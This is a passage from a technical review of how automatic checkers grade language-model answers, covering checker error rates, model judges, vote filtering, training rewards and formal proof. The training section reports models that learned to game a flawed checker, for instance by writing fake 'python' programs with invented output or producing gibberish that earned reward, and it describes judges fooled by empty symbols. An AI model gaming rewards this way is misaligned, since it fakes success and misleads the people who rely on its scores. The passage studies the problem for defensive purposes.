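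The 93.0% partly reflects the choice of tests, however, because about half of all the rewrites involved whitespace or punctuation, and far fewer involved sets. The LaTeX setting rejected similar shares of both: 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets. Finding out which fault matters most in practice would require counting how often each form occurs in real answers, which Xin did not do.

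The audit also found false acceptances. When the answer was off by one, three of the configurations rejected it every time. The cascade accepted all such answers when the reference was 10,000 or more, and no others, because its tolerance is relative. Its false acceptance rate for these answers was 16.0% because 16.0% of the references were that large. Most of the passenger counts and income figures in a company report would be above the threshold.

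Leaving out the generated answers narrows the spread of acceptance rates from 41 percentage points to 31 (57.5% to 88.3%), which is still too large to ignore. The audit covers only final answers, so it doesn't measure how well a checker extracts claims from prose. But a developer could apply its method to a claim checker at little cost, because it needs no labels and runs on ordinary processors.

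### Rule-based checkers and language models as judges

Xin's results fit a wider pattern reported in *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for training language models. The survey found that programs that match answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as judges more often err by accepting wrong ones. In one comparison on 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

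In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on one of the harder datasets. Math-Verify also accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

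Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models re-grade 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models marked 38.5% of these rejected answers correct, and a manual review of 200 answers from that group confirmed all but one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the submitted answer or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

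The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. Xu and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 250,000 problems. If nearly all the other answers passed and were correct, the checker rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers. The two figures differ for the same reason that a 3% false-rejection rate can make most flags false alarms.

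*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of checker on 750 answers to problems chosen because their answers are hard to verify. The last two rows of the table show results for a reward model, a language model trained to score answers, at two different pass marks.

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| `math_reward`, from the training library verl | 89.9% | 0.3% |
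| `math_verify`, from verl | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify library | 61.4% | 1.6% |
| general-verifier, a language model | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath reward model, score of at least 7 | 37.6% | 18.1% |
| AceMath reward model, score of at least 1 | 8.3% | 46.4% |

A rule-based checker accepts an answer only if its code matches the answer to the reference. If it can't parse the notation or has no rule connecting the two forms, it finds no match, and most such programs then return "false", even if the answer is correct. A wrong answer rarely passes, because it would have to match the reference by coincidence.

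A language model can recognise that 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same without needing a rule for each form. But it can also accept an answer without establishing that the values are equal, so irrelevant features of the text can change its verdict. When Huang and colleagues replaced answers with empty symbols, such as a single opening bracket, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted them 44% of the time. Models that wrote out their reasoning before judging were generally easier to fool than xVerify, a model trained to give a verdict directly. The researchers suggest that misleading text can steer the written reasoning.

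Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Unit tests are fixed code, but they often accept faulty programs because they try only some inputs. An arithmetic checker that treats rounded operands as intervals may also err mainly by accepting wrong answers, even though it follows fixed rules. In another study, the AceMath reward model rejected 39.2% of the correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of the wrong ones.

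Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker by running the rule-based one first and having a language model review only the answers it rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. In a claim checker, the reviewing model should check whether the program correctly represents the sentence, since the program is better at arithmetic than the model.

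### What to do with a verdict

The same error can be harmless in one use and serious in another.

| Use of the verdict | Cost of a false rejection | Cost of a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a reader | The reader wastes time | An error stays unmarked |
| Ask the model to revise | A correct figure may become wrong | An error stays in the text |
| Filter several candidate answers | One good candidate is lost | A wrong answer keeps its vote |
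| Reward a model in training | Learning usually slows down | The model may learn the error |

Readers may stop taking warnings seriously if 62% of the flags are false alarms. The checker can show the operands, the formula and the recomputed value next to each flag, so that readers can often see within seconds whether the claim is wrong or the checker misread it. Claims that pass only under a doubtful reading should get a milder mark than clear failures.

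### Asking the model to revise

In 2023, Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested a form of automatic revision called code-based self-verification (*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems*, 2024). They asked GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could run Python, to solve each problem and then verify its answer with more code. The model judged the answer true, false or uncertain, and revised its solution if the verdict was false.

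One problem asks for the smallest positive whole number x that makes 100,000,000 / x⁴ less than 1. The model calculated the fourth root of 100,000,000 and answered 100. Its check substituted 100 into the inequality and returned false, because the quotient is exactly 1. The model then tried 101, which passed. The check caught the error because it tested the condition in the question instead of repeating the first calculation.

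On the MATH benchmark, this method raised accuracy from 69.7% to 73.5%. When the model verified its answers in words instead of code, accuracy was 69.3%, slightly lower than with no verification. On the easier GSM8K problems, the code checks raised accuracy from 92.9% to 94.5%. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, so these gains are mainly of historical interest. The difference between checking in words and in code is more informative, although it also comes from a single old model.

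Solutions that ended with the verdict "true" were correct 95.9% of the time. But only 79.1% of the correct solutions with a true or false verdict had "true". The rest had "false", though some of these may not be false rejections, because the model sometimes revised a solution after a "false" and did not check it again. A system that asks for revisions should therefore check each new version.

Unlike a warning, a request for revision can lead the model to change a correct figure. In the example with 1,000 claims, 29 of the 47 requests would concern correct figures. The request should include the checker's formula and ask whether it fits the sentence, so that the model can explain why its figure is correct. If the request also gives the value the checker computed, the model may copy it. The claim will then pass the next check, but that pass is not independent evidence that the figure is right.

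### Filtering candidate answers before a vote

Another way to improve a model's answer is to have it solve the problem several times and take the most common result. A checker can remove doubtful candidates before the vote. *Not All Votes Count!* (Toh, Ghosal and Poria, 2024) describes a system called PROVE that does this. A model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a second model translated each one into a Python program. PROVE kept only the solutions whose stated answer matched their program's output. If none matched, it kept all 16.

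The tests of PROVE covered 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and eight sets of problems. The second model was usually Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved with the strongest ordinary voting method and with PROVE.

| Model | Ordinary vote | PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.7 | 92.4 |
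| Phi-3-mini | 92.2 | 93.1 |

On a sample of 5,000 solutions, the filter rejected 2.7% of the correct ones and accepted 33.9% of the wrong ones. It could still help a lot, because the right answer needs only more votes than any other answer to win. Suppose six of the 16 solutions give the right answer and eight give the same wrong one. At these average rates, about 5.8 of the right solutions and 2.7 of the wrong ones would remain, so the right answer would win.

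This calculation assumes that the filter catches every kind of wrong solution equally well, but it is much better at catching miscalculations than misreadings, because a program translated from a solution tends to repeat the solution's misreading. Toh and colleagues examined 50 problems that both ordinary voting and PROVE got wrong. Miscalculations made up 20% of the errors with ordinary voting and none of the errors with PROVE, 82% of which came from misunderstanding the problem.

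The large gain for Llama 2 probably overstates what checking alone can do. Phi-3-mini, which translated the solutions into programs, is much better at these problems than Llama 2, and its prompt included the problem as well as the solution. In one published example, the solution had three zebras but the translated program correctly had four, so the translator had corrected the reasoning. When Phi-3-mini checked its own solutions, the gain was only 0.9 percentage points.

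Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) combined a code filter with a reward model in *T1*. A small language model wrote 64 solutions to each problem and a program to check each solution. The reward model then scored the solutions that passed, and the system added up the scores for each final answer. The researchers had trained the small model for these tasks on examples from larger models. With this method, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did better on 500 MATH problems than one with 8 billion, although the larger model had only one attempt at each.

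The filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting problems. Results got worse in geometry and on the hardest of the five difficulty levels. A solution took 574 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) on average, and the code for checking it took 611. The version of the reward model that wrote out its reasoning used 4,431 tokens, so the code check added about 12% to the combined total for the solution and the reward model.

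Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't recover a correct solution it has rejected. This matters little while other correct solutions remain, but on a hard problem only one of the 64 may be correct. A softer method keeps every candidate but gives the failed ones less weight. Zhou and colleagues did this with weights of 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain and 0.2 for false. In one of their examples, six solutions gave the answer 5 and four gave the correct answer, 2. Most of the checks on the 5s had returned false, so the 2s won by 3.5 to 2.3. With 16 solutions per problem, weighted voting reached 84.3% accuracy on MATH, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary vote without checks.

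### Using verdicts as rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and a checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers to a question receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

False rejections reduce what a model can learn, because they make questions with some correct answers appear to have none. Xu and colleagues found that early in training, their rule-based checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% when language models re-labelled the answers. Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that reviews the rule-based checker's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised scores after training by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step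 take 6% longer. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points with a similar arrangement, but training took 25.7% longer.

Training can still work when a checker accepts some wrong answers at random. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a random half of the wrong ones. Correct answers then get an average reward of 1 and wrong answers 0.5, so training still favours the correct ones. In general, the gap between the two averages is 1 − a − r, where a is the rate of false acceptances and r is the rate of false rejections. Random errors narrow this gap, but they don't train the model towards any particular wrong answer.

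Training a model on a checker's verdicts can reinforce wrong answers if the checker consistently accepts them. For example, if it always accepts answers within 10% of the correct value, a near miss gets the same reward as the right answer. Training then doesn't push the model to correct near misses, which are easier to produce. As they become more common, so do the checker's false acceptances, even though its code hasn't changed.

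Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to an exact checker and trained two models for 500 steps, with four answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model solved after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
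|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common LaTeX mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the checker accepted answers within a tolerance, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all the answers to a question then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. The checker's consistent rejection of correct answers with the LaTeX mark did little lasting harm, because the models could avoid it by dropping the mark.

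The two trigger words had very different effects because the models wrote different kinds of answers with them. "Certainly" usually came before a normal solution, so the models kept most of their ability. To include "python", they learned to write something like a program and then invent its output. These answers were usually wrong, and rewarding them made the models unlearn the correct method. When the checker accepted answers with "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited the error and learned almost as well as with the exact checker.

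The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how much its errors would harm the results. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses only above the correct value, or only below it. Either rule accepts fewer wrong answers than a rule that accepts both, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. The researchers think a one-sided rule may push the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

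A 10% tolerance is much wider than those in real graders. Experiments with a third model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, used tolerances as small as 0.01%, the value in `math_equal`. The model's performance levelled off at 0.01% and collapsed at every wider tolerance. These sums have up to six decimal places, so even a 0.01% tolerance can accept many wrong answers. The effect may be weaker where the answers are short whole numbers.

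The main results also held for a model with 32 billion parameters, but the only task was one kind of sum, with errors the researchers had designed. Evidence from more natural settings is similar. Huang and colleagues trained a language model to judge answers and then used its verdicts as a reward. This judge was more accurate than the original model on a fixed test, but after about 450 steps the model in training had learned to get rewards for single symbols or gibberish. Random errors can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, although Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%. They also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

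Developers who use an arithmetic checker as a reward need to look for errors in the checker that a model could exploit repeatedly. One possible error is a rule that passes any text without readable arithmetic, like the one in Zhang's filter for training data. A model could earn the reward by writing its sums in words. Another is a wide interval for rounded operands, which a model could exploit by rounding more heavily.

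Occasional exact checks can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact checker for one training step in ten mostly fixed the stalled learning, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it every second step. Developers should also keep measuring the checker's errors on the model's latest answers. If the reward keeps rising while a stricter check on a sample of answers shows no improvement, the model is probably exploiting an error in the checker.

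## What a passing check does not show

Even a checker that makes no errors can pass every calculation in a wrong solution. Suppose a shop cuts an $80 price by 25% and later raises the reduced price by 25%. A model works out the final price as follows:

> A quarter of $80 is $20, so the price after the cut is 80 − 20 = $60. After the increase it is 60 + 20 = $80.

All three calculations pass, but the right answer is $75. The increase is a quarter of $60, or $15, but the model added the $20 from the cut. A checker would have caught the mistake if the model had written "a quarter of $60 is $20", but the model skipped that calculation, so the text contains no false equation.

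### Correct arithmetic in faulty reasoning

An arithmetic check does not test whether a calculation uses the right operands or whether the question calls for it. The table lists six kinds of error that can occur even when every printed calculation is correct.

| Error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operand | A calculation of kidney function uses yesterday's blood test instead of today's | Comparing the operand with the patient's notes |
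| Wrong formula | The calculation uses a kidney formula that doesn't suit the patient | A library of formulas and their uses |
| False premise | A solution assumes that a triangle is equilateral | Rereading the question |
| Missing step | A calculation for a woman leaves out the factor of 0.85 that the formula requires | A list of the required steps |
| Errors that cancel | Five round trips on a route 12 km long become "10 round trips × 12 km = 120 km" | Checking the length of a round trip |
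| Misstated rule | A solution gives a rule as "perimeter divided by area" but divides the area by the perimeter | Comparing the words with the calculation |

The three medical examples come from *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a study of calculations that doctors use. The triangle example comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which collected right answers with unsound working. The question asks for the largest possible area, and the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, so assuming this without proof still leads to the right answer.

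A calculation can also fail the check even though the final answer is right. If a model writes "120 / 50 = 2.3, so the group needs 3 buses", the quotient should be 2.4, but the group does need 3 buses. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x. A checker should therefore report its verdicts on the steps separately from any verdict on the final answer.

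### EngTrace's design and results

EngTrace, the engineering benchmark whose rounding rules appeared earlier, measures how often solutions with right answers contain wrong arithmetic. Gull and colleagues built it from 150 templates covering chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a Python program that draws realistic values, writes a question and computes the answer and every intermediate value. The values can also change the method. For example, a storm runoff template sometimes describes two kinds of land instead of one, and the solver must then first average their runoff coefficients, weighted by area.

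Eleven models each answered 2,250 questions, 15 versions of each template, without tools. The table shows each model's score for final answers, with half credit for partly right ones, and the share of templates for which it got all 15 versions right. It also shows the share of the model's correct answers in which the arithmetic check flagged a calculation, and the average number of calculations per response that the check could read.

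| Model | Final-answer score (%) | Templates fully solved (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) | Calculations read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8 | 90.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2 | 85.3 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9 | 72.0 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9 | 80.7 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
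| GLM-5.3 | 95.0 | 81.3 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2 | 73.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7 | 69.3 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9 | 51.3 | 23.2 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8 | 31.3 | 14.7 | 3.8 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same final-answer score, but the check flagged 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Part of such gaps comes from how much arithmetic a model writes out, since more calculations mean more chances for a slip. But this can't explain everything, because Qwen3-235B-2507 showed about three times as many readable calculations as DeepSeek and had a flag rate nearly 40 times as high.

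A domain expert read up to 20 flagged calculations per model, from both right and wrong answers, and reached a decision on 189. Of these, 171 (90%) were real slips. The share was lowest for GLM-5.3-Flash, at 12 of 19, so that model's true slip rate is probably below 1.9%.

### What EngTrace's checks missed

To find out what the checks missed, Gull and colleagues had three experts label every step in 300 solutions from five other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The experts found 178 faulty steps in solutions with correct answers, and 175 of them were calculation slips. This is the best evidence for arithmetic checking, which looks for that kind of fault.

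The arithmetic check still caught only 43% of the 178 steps. Of the roughly 100 it missed, at most three were not calculation slips. The check misses slips mainly because it can't extract every calculation and tests results only to the precision their operands allow. Better extraction would therefore help more on these problems than a better understanding of engineering.

Gull and colleagues also had a language model judge every step that the arithmetic check had not flagged. In solutions with correct answers, the two checks together found 36% of the faulty steps. This is lower than the 43% for the arithmetic check alone because the combined figure uses flags from an earlier run of that check. The judge added little in these solutions, where only seven of the 15 steps it flagged were wrong. Across all 300 solutions, including those with wrong answers, the two checks found 60% of the faulty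 steps.

Experts had labelled too few conceptual errors in solutions with correct answers to test whether a checker could catch them, so the researchers planted 60, each misstating a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digit. One original solution calculated the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is the area of the flow divided by the length of the wetted edge, as R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m. The altered version had R = P / A, followed by the same numbers. The arithmetic, intermediate values and final answer were still correct, and none of the fixed-rule checks flagged any of the 60 alterations.

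Language models did somewhat better when they judged the altered steps. Grok 4.6 caught 22 of the 60, GPT-5 caught 20 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the judge in the main evaluation, caught 16 of the 51 it replied to. None of the models flagged the same steps in their original form. They each caught between 43 and 52 of 60 planted one-digit slips.

The fixed rules were bound to miss every altered step, because the alterations left the digits unchanged and an arithmetic check tests only the digits. This result does not measure how common such errors are. When a model has actually learned a wrong rule, it will usually calculate with it too, and the final answer will then often be wrong.

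Experts also read 137 wrong answers from four of the models and recorded the most fundamental error in each. By majority vote, they classed 87 as calculation errors and 39 as errors involving a wrong formula, a wrong setup or an invented value or equation. Calculation errors made up 88% of the experts' verdicts on easy problems, but only 57–58% on intermediate and advanced ones, so an arithmetic check is likely to miss a larger share of errors as problems get harder. Two of the four models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, ran without extended reasoning for this part of the study, which may have increased their share of calculation errors.

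### Offering the models an interpreter

Calculation slips were common, and Gull and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter on 450 of the questions, with up to eight calls per question. Claude used it on 66% of the questions and GPT-5.4 mini on 18%.

| | Final-answer score (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no interpreter | 98.2 | 13.6 |
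| Claude Sonnet 5, interpreter offered | 99.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no interpreter | 86.2 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, interpreter offered | 85.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, extended reasoning, no interpreter | 96.4 | 6.7 |

Neither change in the final-answer score was statistically significant. Claude had little room to improve, and GPT-5.4 mini seldom used the tool. Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini far more. The models decided for themselves when to run code, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they were required to run it.

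Claude ran code on two thirds of the questions, yet its flag rate hardly changed. The study doesn't explain why, but the result fits the earlier point that a model's figures still need checking when it calculates them with code.

### Other measurements of right answers with faulty steps

How often a right answer rests on faulty working depends on the subject and on what counts as a fault. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write one solution to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had a correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error.

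Most of these errors were harmless. Eight were in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors that did not affect the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to count the values of a physical quantity below 14, and it wrongly treated two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, as equal. Both are below 14, so the count was still right. These counts are small, and the labelling was difficult enough that the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

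Mang and colleagues chose 32 competition mathematics questions that a small model had sometimes answered correctly, but only through unsound reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers relied on unsound reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Choosing questions this way makes such errors much more likely than usual, so the results show that stronger models make them too, but not how often they do so in general. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) scored 3 points or fewer for their steps, where covering every expected step earned 7. Some of those solutions may have been valid but brief, or used a different method.

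Wang and colleagues graded medical calculations in four stages: the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% when only the final answer counted to 43.6% when every stage had to be right. Hidden errors in the reasoning explain only part of the drop, because the new test was also stricter about the final answer. The original test allowed a 5% difference, while the new one judged answers by the printed decimals.

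A passing arithmetic check is especially weak evidence of a sound solution when the task is a proof. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave 29 models 200 olympiad-level inequality problems and asked for rigorous solutions. One language-model judge extracted the numerical calculations and ran them in Python, while others looked for logical gaps, conclusions based on a few examples, and unsuitable approximations. On average, the calculation judge rejected 6.8% of the solutions, while the logical-gap judge rejected 85%. OpenAI's o1 answered 62.5% of the problems correctly, but only 8% of its solutions had both a correct answer and steps that passed every judge.

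The models in that study are from 2025 or earlier, and the 6.8% is approximate because the calculation judge agreed with human labels on 71% of the development examples. Even so, the contrast with EngTrace is too large for the judges' errors to explain. An engineering solution consists mostly of calculations, whereas a proof that an inequality holds for all positive numbers may contain hardly any.

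Studies also define a faulty solution differently. The annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counted a solution as faulty if it skipped an essential step, but could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement as an error, but not a missing justification. The wrong quotient in the bus example would be an error in their physics study, but the annotators in the first study could ignore it.

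### Comparing intermediate values

A checker can go beyond arithmetic by comparing a solution with the values a correct one should contain. For the shop price, a checker searching for the $15 increase would flag it as missing. EngTrace searches the response for each expected value, allowing a 0.5% difference and a change of unit. If the search doesn't find a value, a language model checks whether the solution reached it in another form.

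Counting the expected values in a wrong answer can show how far the solution got. Among the four models with the lowest final-answer scores, wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of the expected values, while coincidental matches would account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of a model's wrong answers contained every expected value, which suggests that those solutions went wrong only near the end.

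The method relies on good solutions following the same steps as the reference solution. One question gives the velocity of a flowing liquid, with components u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and asks for its vorticity (a measure of local rotation) at a point where x is 1.3. The reference solution evaluates two derivatives there, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. A model instead simplified the formula to 3x and calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its solution was correct but contained only one of the three expected values. A low score is therefore a reason to read the solution, but shouldn't count as a failure by itself.

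The reference values also have to be right, and consistent arithmetic doesn't guarantee that. When experts reviewed EngTrace's templates, the researchers mixed in 20 with planted errors, such as a physical constant ten times too large or kilopascals converted to pascals with a factor of 100. In 15 of them, the program carried the error through every later step to the answer, so the printed calculations were consistent. The experts solved one version of each problem by hand before seeing the reference solution, and they rejected every template with a planted error. Published reference answers can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically unsound.

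Ordinary text usually comes without reference values, but a developer can sometimes supply the formulas. Wang and colleagues built a system that finds the formula in a library of medical calculators and has the model write Python code for it. On questions with an equation, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.9% to 64.4%. The system still has to find the right formula for the patient, and the model has to extract the right values. In EngTrace, supplying the equations raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 81.0% to 87.8% but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini, which suggests that forgetting a formula is seldom the reason stronger models fail such problems.

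### Solving the problem again

A checker can also have a second model solve the question without seeing the first answer. For the shop price, the second model would probably calculate 80 × 0.75 × 1.25 = 75, which would expose the error. This method can catch wrong operands and missing steps that recalculating the printed sums can't. It fails if the second model makes the same mistake, as it might with the earlier pizza problem, where a natural misreading added a person.

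Agreement between two answers is also weak evidence that the steps behind either were sound. Mang and colleagues noticed solutions in which the right result appeared suddenly after confused or invalid working, and called these jumps "miracle steps". They then had the model answer the same problems without any working. For 83% of the problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among the model's 64 most likely replies, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound working. They think memorised answers probably explain part of this. If so, two models could agree on a published problem because both have memorised the answer.

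The written steps may therefore not be how the model reached its answer, and no check of the text can settle whether they are. The same limit applies to systems that keep detailed records of their work. *StructureClaw* (2026) describes language-model agents for structural engineering tasks and a record of whether each stage produced the expected file and passed its checks. The paper warns that the record doesn't reveal unrecorded reasoning or show that the checks are complete.

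Changing the numbers in a question makes a model less likely to pass through memory or coincidence. Mang and colleagues give the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. The result is right, but the same method would turn 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. EngTrace similarly uses 15 versions of each template. The model gpt-oss-20b scored 80.8% on individual questions but solved every version of only 31.3% of the templates. Some of those failures will be ordinary slips rather than unsound methods. The approach also needs a correct answer for each new set of numbers, which is easier to produce for a template than for a question a user has typed.

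### Using a model to judge the reasoning

A language model can flag a faulty premise or a poorly chosen formula, which an arithmetic check cannot. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as judges of their 237 physics solutions. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions a judge flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Without the reference answer, the judges averaged 64%, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 84%.

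When the researchers supplied the correct answer, the average rose to 80%, but the judges did not get better at checking the reasoning. The share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points, and they could flag these by comparing the two answers. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a faulty step, they did no better than before, and possibly worse.

The answer supplied to the judges strongly affected their verdicts. In a further experiment, the researchers took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that those answers were correct. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the judges were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% without an answer and 19% when told the wrong answer was correct. In 177 cases, a judge working without an answer had identified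 exactly the step where the solution first went wrong. When told that the solution's answer was correct, the judges passed 98 of these.

Conversely, when the researchers gave the judges a wrong answer and presented it as correct, the share of sound solutions that the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In most of the new flags, the judge named a particular step in the reasoning, even though the labels listed no error there. A judge's detailed criticism is therefore weak evidence of an error if the judge already believes the answer is wrong.

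For this reason, a developer should first have the judge assess the steps without the reference answer, and compare the final answers separately. It may also be wise to withhold the arithmetic verdicts at that stage. The experiment didn't test their effect, but including "all calculations passed" in the prompt could make the judge lenient for a similar reason.

Model judges seem to be more reliable when each one checks for a single kind of fault. Sheng and colleagues found that a single model asked to assess a whole solution agreed poorly with human labels, while separate judges for separate faults agreed much better. The judge for logical gaps matched the human labels on 96% of the development examples. That result comes from inequality problems, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison on their own kind of text.

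### Formal proof

Formal proof gives a much stronger guarantee than a judge's opinion. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or models write mathematical statements and their proofs as code. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check one another's proofs by hand. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026) that users need to trust only a small core program, called the kernel, and can export a proof for other software to check.

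Lean rejects a proof with a missing step or an unproved assumption, so it can find gaps that an arithmetic check would miss. Lean checks every proof the same way, so a model can write the proof. De Moura mentions that the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof.

The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may not match the question. With Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, both of these statements about the shop price have valid proofs:

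```lean
import Mathlib

example : (80 : ℚ) * (1 - 1/4) * (1 + 1/4) = 75 := by norm_num
example : (80 : ℚ) - 20 + 20 = 80 := by norm_num
```

Lean accepts both equations because both are true, but only the first represents the question correctly. The second repeats the model's mistake. Someone still has to compare the Lean statement with the question's original wording, as they would with a Python expression.

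In mathematics, experts can often agree on the statement before anyone attempts a proof, and formalising the proof is worth the effort when the argument is long or subtle. The bus company's forecast takes one line to calculate, and a proof would add almost nothing to an exact computation. The main uncertainty is whether a 10% fare rise would lose the company 5% of its passengers. Lean can prove what follows from that assumption, but testing it requires evidence about passengers.
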